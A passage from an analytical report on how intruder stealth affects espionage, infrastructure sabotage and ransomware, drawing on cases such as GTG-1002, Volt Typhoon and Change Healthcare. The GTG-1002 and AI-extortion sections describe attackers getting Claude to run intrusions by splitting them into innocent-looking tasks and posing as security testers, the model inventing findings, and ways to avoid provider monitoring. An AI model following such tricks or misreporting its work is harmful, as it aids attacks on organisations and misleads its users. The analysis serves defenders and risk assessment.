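| Following officials' calls or email | As long as he wants new material | Future material, and confidence in recent material |
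| Misleading investigators through their own wiretaps | As long as the deception lasts | Almost everything |
| Finding flaws in stolen source code | Until he has used the flaws | Any flaw that the maker fixes first |
| Reaching a partner's network through the victim's | Until he has separate access there | The route, and perhaps the partner's trust in it |
| Copying personnel or identity records | Until the copy is out | Some value, as the victim warns or moves people |
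| Copying designs | Until the copy is out | Very little |

Stealing an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is similar to stealing designs. The one-act formula fits both kinds of theft better than the steady one. Stealth matters most consistently when the aim is to monitor officials' communications, and that monitoring is also what made Salt Typhoon so alarming. A risk assessment with a single entry for "espionage" would therefore overstate the importance of stealth for some thefts and understate it for others.

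### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) was the first published report of a spying campaign carried out mostly by an AI model. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and connected it to ordinary open-source security software. After a human operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

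Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets, approved main steps such as moving from exploration to exploitation and using stolen passwords, and decided what to take. Anthropic's shorter summary says they made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. In one example, the model spent two to six hours getting into a database, copying its contents and sorting them by intelligence value, and the human then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

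The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it included no indicators of compromise (the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder), according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that detections for them already existed. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders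 still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done just as well. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The model had actually made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

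Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and research labs. He also qualified the claim of autonomy, saying that people had built the framework, which he called the hardest part of the system, and that the model waited for human review between steps. The 80–90% figure therefore covers running the attacks but not preparing them. Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten. If one or two operators can do the work of ten, that is still a large uplift, and the model does not need to do anything a skilled human could not.

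The critics' complaint about missing detail is harder to answer, because Anthropic published no dwell time for any victim and did not say whether any of them had noticed the intrusion. Beaumont's remark about existing detections suggests that a well-monitored network could have caught these tools, but this is untested, and a handful of the targets did not stop them in time. The case is good evidence that AI can let a spy attack more organisations at once, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an AI agent is harder to detect than a human on a victim's network.

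In such a campaign, stealth would matter for keeping access to the target. The model's own tasks took hours, but Anthropic believes the group then handed its continuing access to other teams for longer operations. An agent that works quickly but is easy to detect could copy a database before anyone responded and still lose those teams the months of access they wanted.

### Detection by the AI provider

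Anthropic detected GTG-1002 through the group's sustained use of Claude. While a victim sees traces of an intruder on one network, the provider of an AI model sees the requests and answers behind every attack that runs through its service, so a single investigation led Anthropic to about 30 targets. Staying quiet on a victim's network does not hide an intruder from the provider. To avoid the provider's notice, the intruder has to make his requests look innocent.

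The provider has less power to end the intrusion. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations "as appropriate". A ban cuts off the spy's access to the model, but stolen passwords and backdoors keep working until the victim changes the passwords and removes the backdoors, and other teams can use them without Claude. The harm to a victim therefore falls only if the victim receives the warning and acts on it.

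A spy who is banned also learns that somebody has found him, possibly before the victim knows. If he reacts like the intruder in the simulation by MacDonald and colleagues, he will take what he can while he still has access. A victim that finds the spy first can say nothing, watch him and feed him false information. It loses that option if the provider bans him first, but most victims have no deception planned, and for them an early warning is worth far more.

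How much provider monitoring changes the value of stealth depends on how fast the monitoring works, and nobody has published that speed. Suppose victims alone would evict a spy after 176 days on average, the mean that corresponds to Mandiant's median. Suppose also that detection by the provider alone would get him evicted after 30 days on average, an illustrative figure. If the two work independently at constant rates, he keeps access for about 26 days on average. If his AI agent became stealthy enough to double the time victims alone would take, he would keep access for about 28 days, only two days longer. Without the provider, the same improvement would raise his expected access during a year from 154 days to 227. A measurement of stealth against network defenders therefore matters much less for a model that its provider monitors well than for one that a spy can run on his own machines.

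Spies may avoid monitored models. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build something in-house, and suggested that GTG-1002 had wanted Washington to notice it. This is possible, but her suggestion is weakened by GTG-20006, which also used Claude in the months after Anthropic had publicised the first case, and whose targets look like those of ordinary espionage. It seems more likely that some spies accept the risk of exposure because the best commercial models are useful or because they expect to replace a banned account. However, all this evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see only the use of its own models and so cannot know how many groups use something else.

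Monitoring can also fail on the provider's own service. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so their requests arrived under a legitimate customer's name. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. This shows a good deal of both misuse and enforcement, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from the number without an estimate of how many accounts Anthropic missed and how long the banned ones had been active.

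## Pre-positioning in critical infrastructure

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system now in order to disrupt it later. A saboteur waiting for a war may enter a power utility through the same kind of router as a spy, but he takes little and breaks nothing, because he wants to be able to cut off the electricity when the war comes. Unlike the spy, who learns something every day he is inside a network, the saboteur gains almost nothing from his access until then.

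Pre-positioned access lets an intruder wait until a crisis to decide whether to attack. Gaining and maintaining the access takes modest resources, and until it is used the victim loses little beyond some passwords and technical drawings. The access has no guaranteed duration, because a defender can end it on any day. If it still works when the intruder chooses to attack, the result may be a blackout or a town without water.

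### From entry to trigger

Utilities usually run an information technology (IT) network for email, billing and records, and an operational technology (OT) network that controls physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. An intruder normally enters through the IT network and then has to work towards the OT network, and some steps require staying hidden for longer than others.

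| Step | What the intruder does | How long he needs secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Gets into the IT network | Until he has a second way in, perhaps hours or days |
| Movement | Finds a route to the control systems | Days to months |
| Learning | Copies diagrams and operating procedures | While he copies, and afterwards if the utility would respond by changing its layout |
| Waiting | Keeps the access working | Until the chosen moment, perhaps years |
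| Triggering | Stops or damages equipment | Minutes to hours, then not at all unless he plans a second strike |

Waiting is the longest step but not necessarily the riskiest, because an intruder who does nothing leaves few traces. As a hypothetical example, suppose an intruder explores a network for ten days, with a 5% chance of eviction each day, and then waits 355 days at 0.1% a day. He has a 42% chance of still having access after a year. Halving the daily risk during exploration raises that to 54%, while halving it during the wait raises it to 50%. An intruder's stealth over a few days of exploration can therefore matter to a plan that takes a year.

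### Volt Typhoon

The best-known case of pre-positioning is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. The main official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory by CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies confirmed that the group had broken into several American organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, including some in Guam. They found signs that it had kept its access to some victims' IT networks for at least five years.

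The five-year figure refers to IT networks, not to control systems. The advisory gives less detail about how close the group came to physical equipment. In one confirmed case, the intruders reached a control system and could have moved to a second. In another, at a water utility, they spent nine months moving through the network to a server next to the control systems. Connection details stored on that server may have given them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

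The agencies assess "with high confidence" that the group is preparing to disrupt OT. No agency has published an order to attack, so the case for sabotage rests on the group's behaviour. Its targets make little sense for ordinary espionage. Once it had working accounts, it did very little except look around and renew its stolen passwords. The documents it took included diagrams of switchgear and other control equipment. This is good evidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these systems, but it does not show how likely China is to use that ability. China denies any involvement.

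While they waited, the intruders returned to the same organisations over several years to check that their access still worked. In one network they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, and in another they copied it twice in nine months. An intruder who does this can keep access after a routine password change, but each visit gives the defender another chance to notice him.

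Later official statements do not suggest that the threat has passed. CISA's *People's Republic of China Cyber Threat*, a standing guidance page, calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, business and infrastructure networks. In 2025 CISA and its foreign partners warned of a sustained Chinese campaign to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure around the world. But that warning was about espionage. Spies can use critical infrastructure such as phone networks to intercept communications, so long-term access does not by itself show that anyone plans sabotage.

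### Ten months in Littleton

One victim that has spoken publicly is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serve two Massachusetts towns with a combined population of about 15,000. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* dates the intrusion to February 2023. The intruders came in through a firewall flaw, according to an interview with the utility's general manager, Nick Lawler, by Lyons of The Register. The manufacturer had issued a fix in December 2022, but the contractor who ran the utility's systems had not installed it by August 2023.

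The FBI phoned Lawler on a Friday in November 2023 and told him that his utility was one of about 200 victims. He thought the call was a scam. Federal agents arrived the following Monday, and sensors that the utility had recently begun installing on its operational technology helped confirm where the intruders had been. Federal officials wanted to watch the intruders, so the utility did not remove them immediately. This left the network exposed for about another month, according to the American Public Power Association. Lawler told Lyons that knowingly leaving the hole open made him more uneasy than anything that had happened before. The intruders were out a week before Christmas, and the utility then rebuilt its network from scratch.

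The dwell time was therefore about nine months, and the access lasted about ten. In the last month the access was worth much less to the intruders, because officials were watching and could have cut it off. Officials might still have been too slow to stop an attack, since an intruder already next to the controls may need only minutes.

Accounts differ on how close the intruders came to the utility's OT. Dragos, the security firm that supplied the sensors, found activity near it and lists mixed IT and OT traffic on one network among the utility's problems. The American Public Power Association likewise describes a flat network, in which anyone with administrator passwords could reach everything. But MITRE's *Dark Reading*, which summarises a trade-press article, credits network separation with keeping the intruders out of the OT. The first two accounts draw directly on people who worked on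 the case, though Dragos also has a product to sell. If they are right, luck or the intruders' lack of interest protected the town's power as much as network design did.

The intruders' purpose is also uncertain. A Dragos expert told The Record that they wanted OT operating procedures and grid layout data, which would help someone planning an attack. Lawler doubted that they had compromised anything related to the substation, and could think of no reason they chose Littleton except "we had a hole and they found it." Both could be right, since a group that can gain access for possible later use with little effort may take whatever it can get.

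### Attacks that went ahead

Intruders have used such access elsewhere. On 12 December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million users for days, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Hackers Were Inside Ukraine Telecoms Giant For Months, Says Cyberespionage Chief*. The attack wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Illia Vitiuk, head of cyber security at Ukraine's security service, said in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2024) that the hackers had been inside since at least May and had probably had full access since November. His service suspects Russian intelligence of the attack.

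The hackers were therefore inside for more than six months, but probably had full access for only two to six weeks before they struck. Ukrainian investigators worked out these dates only after the attack. The hackers may also have used the earlier months for spying. The investigators think the hackers could have stolen personal information and intercepted text messages (The Moscow Times, 2024). Kyivstar had restored its service by 20 December.

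According to Babel's *Reuters*, another account of Vitiuk's interview, the attackers had also planned several strikes in a row to keep people without communications for as long as possible. Unlike a single strike, a plan like that requires the attackers to keep some access after the first strike, when everybody is looking for them.

On 29 December 2025, during snow and frost, attackers struck Poland's energy sector. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers damaged control equipment at the farms, so the grid operator lost contact with the sites and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

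The intruders at the large heat plant stayed hidden for a long time, stole sensitive operational information and gained powerful accounts. Stealth let them prepare the attack, but when they launched software to destroy the plant's data, the plant's EDR software automatically blocked it.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse after a much shorter intrusion. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* dates the first activity in the plant's network to 18 December, eleven days before the attack. The intruder tried to log in to the plant's firewall twice, three days apart, and failed both times. The intruder also scanned the internal network on a Sunday and connected to three industrial controllers on Christmas Day. The plant's logs recorded much of this, but nobody acted on it.

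On the 29th the intruder became active at about 5:30 in the morning and attacked the control systems at about 7:00, stopping a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began recovery work at about 7:30, while he was still in the network, and he stayed there until about 10:10. Staff at first blamed the failure on contractors doing maintenance at the plant. They still restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or power. The operators could limit the harm without detecting the attack because a stopped turbine has to be restarted whatever the cause. But blaming the contractors could have led to serious harm if the intruder had attacked again that morning.

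CERT Polska investigated this attack only because it knew of the others that day, and it needed more than three months to reconstruct what happened. It links the infrastructure used in the wider campaign to a group called Static Tundra. Other security firms suspect Sandworm, which is also linked to Russia, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. The intruder needed to stay hidden for the same length of time whichever group was responsible.

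The Polish cases suggest that not all infrastructure sabotage requires years of secrecy. An attacker who chooses the date and targets a poorly monitored plant may need to stay hidden for less than two weeks. The attacker needs to stay hidden for years only if they must be ready for a crisis whose timing they don't control.

### When to use hidden access

The choice between striking and waiting is the subject of Axelrod and Iliev's model. In it, S (stealth) is the chance that a resource survives being used, and P (persistence) the chance that it survives a period without use. Solving the earlier equation for the value of the resource gives

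V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

where T is the level of stakes, s, at which the attacker acts, G(T) his average gain from acting and w the discount on later gains.

The best threshold follows from comparing the two choices. Using the resource now brings s, plus a discounted chance of using it again, worth wSV. Holding it brings wPV. The attacker should therefore act when

s ≥ w(P − S)V

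High stealth favours using a resource early, because the attacker gives up little by using it, and nothing if stealth (S) equals persistence (P). The attacker has more reason to wait when persistence is high, because the resource will probably still work when the stakes are higher.

This example assumes that an attacker has a foothold in a power grid and that each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Axelrod and Iliev suggest such a skewed scale for international affairs, where rare big events matter far more than typical ones. With w at 0.9, their equation gives the following results.

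| Persistence | Stealth (their sense) | Best policy | Value of the foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Act at 16 or more | 18.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Act at 8 or more | 12.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Act at 4 or more | 40.0 |

The top row is probably closest to Volt Typhoon. A quiet foothold may last for years, but the utility would search its whole network after a blackout, so the attacker saves the foothold for a major crisis. Axelrod and Iliev judge that Stuxnet, by contrast, had low persistence, because it relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might have fixed. They judge that its stealth was comparatively good, because it hid the damage it was doing. Their model predicts that Stuxnet's makers would use it as soon as possible, which the makers apparently did.

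On these numbers, hunting for intruders is worthwhile, though it may bring some attacks forward. In the second row, utilities hunt for intruders and cut persistence from 0.9 to 0.5. The foothold loses about 31% of its value, but the attacker becomes willing to use it in a less serious crisis, so his chance of acting in the first year rises from 33% to 50%. His chance of ever acting falls from 83% to 67% because he more often loses the foothold before he uses it.

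"Stealth" in this model is narrower than the everyday word and covers only what happens once an intruder uses his access. If he waits unnoticed in a utility's network for three years, his success at hiding counts towards persistence, because he has not yet used the access. Security specialists use "persistence" differently, to mean an intruder's ability to keep access. A test showing that an AI agent can remain unnoticed in a network bears on P, and a higher P makes an attacker more patient. Entering the result as S would wrongly suggest that he will strike sooner.

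Persistence is hard to estimate from cases like Volt Typhoon. A foothold with an annual persistence of 0.9 has a 59% chance of lasting five years, and one with 0.5 has a 3% chance. Some of the group's footholds lasted that long, but nobody knows how many it started with, so these could be typical or rare survivors. Axelrod and Iliev offer a benchmark from two web browsers, in which other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found over three years. That implies a persistence close to 1. But access can depend on more than a secret flaw. In Littleton, the flaw was public and a fix existed, but the access survived because a contractor had not installed it.

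Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, because attackers may be saving their best resources. A quiet decade in the power sector is therefore weak evidence that nobody could cause a blackout.

### Losing access and getting it back

Detection matters to a waiting saboteur mainly because it can lead to eviction, but it doesn't always do so quickly. Littleton's defenders chose to leave the intruders in place for a month. Eviction also takes a lot of work. CISA advises Volt Typhoon's victims to assume that the intruders have every account on the network, cut the network off from the internet, reset all passwords and check the settings of every network device. If a utility omits a step, the same intruders may get back in.

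Evicted intruders also try to return. Volt Typhoon routed its traffic through a network of hijacked office and home routers. Its software did not survive a restart, so it lost a router whenever the owner switched it off. Defense One (2024) reports that attempts to break into such routers again rose sharply in December 2023. The routers only relayed traffic, so the case does not show how easily the group could get back into a power company. An intruder who could return within days would lose little from being caught, but the crisis may come before he gets back in.

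Defenders can also evict an intruder they have never noticed. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) models a defender who gets no information about the attacker and can only renew each machine, password or key from time to time. The paper proves that renewing at regular intervals is a best response if the attacker's delay before each new attempt is random and has the same distribution every time. Suppose a utility renews a system every 90 days, and an intruder who starts again immediately needs 30 days to get back in. He controls the system for 60 of every 90 days, so he has a 67% chance of controlling it at a randomly chosen moment, however well he hides. If the utility renews the system every 30 days instead, he never gains control.

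In the model, each renewal removes the intruder completely. Real renewals are often partial, and an intruder who repeatedly copies password databases, as Volt Typhoon did, can keep its access through them. Still, thorough renewal limits the value of stealth, because even an AI agent that no monitoring could detect would lose its access when the machine was rebuilt.

An attacker can also spread the risk over many victims. If he has footholds in 200 utilities and plans to attack in exactly a year, and the mean time to eviction is 100 days, as in the earlier worked example, about five footholds would survive on average. If the mean time to eviction doubled, about 32 would. An attacker who wants to black out as many places as possible therefore gains about sixfold from the extra stealth, just as he would with a single target. But an attacker who needs only one blackout anywhere, perhaps to frighten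 the public, gains almost nothing, because he already has a 99.5% chance that at least one foothold survives.

That calculation treats the evictions as independent, which makes the attacker's position look stronger than it is. A group can lose many footholds at once after a single discovery, especially if it uses the same methods everywhere. The FBI had a list of about 200 victims when it called Littleton, and the 2024 advisory described what every utility in the country should look for.

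### Whether exposed access can still coerce

It can be argued that discovery may also help the intruder, because a threat can influence only people who know about it. If China wants Washington to hesitate before defending Taiwan, a hidden ability to disrupt American ports and power grids does nothing until China uses it. Once that ability is exposed, American leaders know that a war might reach their own towns. On this view, the 2024 advisory helped China send that warning, and Volt Typhoon's access kept some of its value as a deterrent even where utilities removed it.

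This is partly right, but a threat weakens if the other side can remove the means of carrying it out. Axelrod and Iliev describe a parallel from trade. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain, China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals, which are needed for electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that nobody could threaten them in the same way again. Littleton did something similar when it rebuilt its network. Rebuilding a small utility's network took months, whereas replacing a mineral supply takes years, which suggests that exposed cyber access loses its coercive value faster.

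A defender of the argument could answer that the threat comes from the footholds nobody has found, not from the one in Littleton. American officials have said that any count of Volt Typhoon's victims is probably too low, and each discovery makes it more believable that others remain. This seems right, but it means the coercive value still depends on stealth, because the threat is credible only while some access stays hidden or the group can plausibly regain it. If utilities found and evicted every intruder within a week, publishing the cases would reassure people.

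China's denial also makes the signal harder to interpret, because a government that denies having the access cannot easily say what it wants in return for not using it. The denial may not matter much if American leaders don't believe it, and an ambiguous threat may even be safer to make. Axelrod and Iliev leave deterrence to future work. Outsiders would struggle to establish whether exposed access has ever changed a government's decision, since leaders rarely admit they were deterred.

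Open attacks send a clearer message. Vitiuk called the attack on Kyivstar "a big warning" to the whole Western world. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran hurried its 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet. That attack spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company promptly noticed and stopped it, and finished cleaning up within four days. Being noticed did little to weaken the message, and an attacker who mainly wants to send one can act quickly and has little use for years of hidden access.

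A risk assessor can allow for coercion by counting it separately from disruption. In the earlier example of disruption on day 365, with a mean time to eviction of 100 days, the sensitivity to detection was 3.65. Suppose a fifth of the expected harm came instead from fear of the access, and faster eviction did not reduce that part. The overall sensitivity would fall to 2.92, still far higher than the sensitivity for a year of spying. Coercion would have to make up nearly three-quarters of the expected harm for the overall sensitivity to fall to 1.

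## Ransomware and extortion

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key, and then offer to sell the key. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Either way, the attackers have to reveal the attack to get paid, so they need to go unnoticed only until they have copied what they want and encrypted enough systems to hurt the victim, which usually takes days.

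### From first infection to ransom note

Often one group breaks in and another carries out the extortion. The first group infects many computers with little effort, for instance through fake software updates, and passes the access to the second. Kutscher's team at Mandiant investigated a case in 2025 that began when someone visited a compromised website, which put a malicious downloader on their machine. After about 70 minutes of inactivity, the downloader installed a tool belonging to a second group. About 45 minutes later, that group began exploring the network. It stole passwords, spread to other machines and copied terabytes of data, then destroyed the backups and encrypted the victim's computers.

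Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives typical times for some of the later phases. It covers 661 cases that the security firm handled between November 2024 and October 2025, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Intruders typically tried to reach Active Directory, the Windows service that controls accounts and permissions across a network, 3.4 hours after getting in, and copied data out about 79 hours after the attack began.

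| Phase | Time | What eviction at this point still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Second group gains access | 22 seconds after the first group (median, 2025) | Theft and encryption |
| Second group starts work | 45 minutes after gaining access (one case) | Theft and encryption |
| Attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours after entry (median) | Usually theft and encryption |
| Copying of data | 79 hours after the start | Encryption |
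| Ransom note | 5 days after entry (median where the attacker gave notice) | Further spread |

The rows come from different samples, and the 79 hours covers all types of attack, so no single attack need follow this timetable.

Sophos also found that detection came only 1.9 hours after the copying. The gap may be short because ransomware attackers encrypt soon after they finish copying, and the encryption may be the first thing defenders notice. It is therefore weak evidence that defenders came close to catching the thieves.

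### Dwell time in ransomware cases

Kutscher's team reports a median dwell time of nine days in its 2025 ransomware cases. The median was five days when the attacker announced the attack, eight when an outsider warned the victim and 12 when the victim found the intruder. The last figure is probably the highest because fast attackers deliver their ransom note before anyone finds them, which leaves the slower ones for victims to discover.

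None of these ransomware intrusions went undetected for more than a year, compared with 7% of Mandiant's other cases. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, according to Mandiant.

Mandiant does not state how many ransomware cases it counted. The published percentages for dwell time and for who detected the attack all fit a sample of 27, or a small multiple of 27, so a few unusual cases could move the medians. The full report claims that ransomware operators have "collapsed" dwell times, but its figures don't support this. The share of ransomware cases detected within a week fell from 56.5% in 2024 to 48.1% in 2025. Across all of Mandiant's investigations, the median dwell time for attacks that the attacker announced rose from five days in 2024 (Google Cloud, 2025) to seven in 2025. Samples this small are better evidence that ransomware dwell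 times are short than that they are rising or falling.

Sophos reports a shorter median of three days, but this covers all kinds of attack together. The median was five days for organisations that called in its incident responders and two for customers whose networks it already monitored. Among incident-response cases in 2024, Sophos (2025) found a median of four days for ransomware and 11.5 days for all other attacks.

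A five-day attack is short compared with espionage, but long enough for a good defender to interrupt. By the one-act formula given earlier, it succeeds 95% of the time against a victim that takes 100 days on average to evict an intruder, and 8% of the time against one that takes two days. If the attacker became stealthy enough to double both averages, the success rates would rise to 98% and 29%. As in the earlier example of the one-day theft, extra stealth matters mainly against a well-monitored victim.

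### What the 22-second hand-off measures

The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. This interval ends at the first activity Mandiant can attribute to the second group, which is often the first group's malware automatically installing the second group's. Nobody from the second group has to be present for this. They may start work at once or come back later, and they still have to find the valuable data, copy it and encrypt the systems, so the whole attack takes longer than the measured interval.

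The 22-second figure also applies only to intrusions with a hand-off, which made up 9% of Kutscher's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. It is a median, and the hand-off took 70 minutes in the case that began with a compromised website.

Defenders no longer have the time that the first group used to spend looking for a buyer. In 2022, a technician who cleaned an infected laptop the same afternoon might have removed the access before anyone dangerous bought it. Losing eight hours shortens a five-day attack by only about 7%, but those hours came when the intruder controlled only one machine and was easiest to remove. Mandiant therefore advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent.

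### Speed and timing instead of concealment

Attackers can also choose a time when nobody will respond. Sophos found that they launched 88% of ransomware outside working hours in the victim's time zone. If working hours are 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday, they make up 50 of the week's 168 hours, so 70% of attacks launched at random times would fall outside them. Attackers therefore do seem to prefer nights and weekends, but less strongly than it first appears. For data theft the figure was 79%, which is not far above the 70% expected by chance.

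An attacker who starts encrypting on a Friday evening may set off many alarms and still succeed if nobody reads them until Monday, the 64-hour delay that Schwartau warned about in 1998. Such an attack relies more on slow reaction than on late detection, and a company can counter it by having someone on call with the authority to disconnect systems.

Sophos predicts that pressure to outrun defenders may make intruders noisier than they would like. This is plausible because an intruder in a hurry has less time to check what the victim is monitoring.

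### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare processes insurance claims and payments for American hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. In May 2024, Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that criminals had used stolen credentials on 12 February to enter one of Change Healthcare's remote-access portals, which lacked multi-factor authentication. Change Healthcare later told patients that the intruders had copied data between 17 and 20 February. The intruders encrypted its systems on 21 February, nine days after getting in.

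UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to stop the ransomware from spreading, so pharmacies and hospitals across the country lost their usual way of processing claims. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. In April another group, RansomHub, claimed to have the stolen data and demanded more money. The company eventually estimated that the theft affected about 190 million people.

If the company had detected and evicted the intruders by 16 February, it would have prevented both the theft and the outage. Evicting them late on 20 February would still have kept its payment systems running, but the medical data would already have been stolen. After the encryption, a fast response could only shorten the outage.

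The federal agency described earlier needed about a day to contain its intruders after it detected them. At that speed, Change would have had to detect the break-in by about 15 February to save all its data, and by about 19 February to save its systems. Requiring a second proof of identity at the portal might have kept the criminals out without any detection.

More stealth would not have helped the attackers here, because nobody evicted them before they finished. It might have helped if Change had been watching the portal closely. An assessor who looks only at successful attacks will tend to underrate stealth, because they miss the attacks that failed for lack of it.

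Some extortionists want secrecy even after they send the ransom note. Kutscher's team warns that intruders hide backdoors in the systems that victims use to rebuild their networks, so that the recovery reinfects them. An attacker who plans a second demand or a second attack needs that backdoor to stay hidden, though he no longer needs to hide the first attack.

### Destroying the backups

A quick attack may not earn much, because a victim with working backups can refuse to pay for the key. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations in 17 countries that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Of those whose data the attackers encrypted, 66% restored some of it from backups and 48% paid, and some did both. An attacker who wants a large ransom therefore has good reason to find and destroy the backups first.

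In one case that Kutscher's team investigated, intruders took passwords from the victim's backup servers and used them to delete millions of items stored in the cloud and dozens of local backups. In another, the backup data survived because it was on storage that could not be altered. But the intruders had deleted the settings that connected that storage to the victim's servers, and the victim needed lengthy help from the manufacturer before it could begin recovering.

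Finding the backups and getting control of them takes time, and deleting them in bulk is easy to notice. This should make monitored companies harder to extort. If the search adds two days to a five-day attack, the chance of success falls from 8% to 3% against a victim that takes two days on average to evict an intruder, but only from 95% to 93% against one that takes 100 days. A criminal who wants a large ransom from a well-defended company therefore depends on stealth much more than one who encrypts a small firm's files.

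However, the noisiest work comes at the end. Kutscher's team calls destroying the backups the final stage of the compromise, and an alarm that sounds then may leave defenders too little time to prevent the encryption. Such an alarm resembles the inner-door sensor in Bennett and Sasser's example, which rarely helped even though it nearly always worked. Monitoring helps more if it detects the earlier search for backup servers and their passwords.

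Large organisations also remain attractive targets even though they defend themselves better. In Sophos's survey, those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped 46% of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 34% for those with 100 to 250. The median demand was about $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion, about 40 times as much. The first comparison groups organisations by staff and the second by revenue, but the much larger demand seems to more than make up for the modestly lower chance of success.

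### Attacks stopped before encryption

The same survey is the broadest recent evidence on interrupted attacks. Respondents reported stopping 41% of attacks before encryption, while 56% ended with encrypted data. The share ending in encryption was 76% in the 2023 edition and 50% in 2025, so defenders appear to have become much better at preventing encryption and then somewhat worse.

These figures may be inaccurate because Sophos, which commissioned the survey, sells security products, and respondents were describing their own performance. Some may have counted a blocked email as a ransomware attack they stopped, which would overstate defenders' success. Others may have removed an intruder on the first day without learning that he planned to use ransomware, which would understate it. Nobody knows which mistake is more common.

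Sophos also asked whether the victim's firewall had identified the attack. Attackers encrypted data 50% of the time when the firewall identified the attack before the ransomware ran, and 71% of the time when it never did. Sophos, which makes firewalls, presents this as evidence of their value, but organisations with effective firewalls probably also have better staff and backups, which could explain the difference. If detecting an attack reliably led to evicting the attackers in time, the 50% figure would be close to zero.

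One of Kutscher's cases is closer to a controlled comparison, because the same victim was attacked twice. In the first attack, an employee downloaded a doctored copy of a common administration program, and a ransomware group used it to steal customer data and encrypt systems. While Mandiant was still helping with the recovery, the group that had provided the initial access got back in through another doctored program and passed its access to a second extortion group. These intruders spread to other machines and created new accounts, but the security team removed them within two hours. Kutscher's team credits the vigilance that followed the first attack. The two extortion groups may have differed in skill. Few organisations have outside investigators already at work, so most should not expect to respond this fast. Still, the case suggests that an attentive defender can stop an intrusion that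 would have succeeded a little earlier.

An interrupted attack can still do harm. Sophos found that some ransomware groups had already copied data by the time the victim blocked their encryption. Such a victim keeps its systems running but may still face a demand for money to keep the data private. Other groups take even less time by skipping encryption and stealing data from many organisations at once through a single software flaw.

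### Extortion with AI

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. He threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting the victims' files, and some of his demands exceeded $500,000. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the amounts demanded, and wrote the ransom notes.

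Claude also helped disguise some of the hacking tools from antivirus software. But Anthropic's account does not compare victims who noticed the intruder with victims who didn't, so outsiders cannot tell whether the disguise changed the result. Claude most clearly helped by saving labour, since it did work across 17 victims that would otherwise have needed a team. The criminal needed to stay hidden at each victim only until he had copied the data, and then he wrote to the victim himself.

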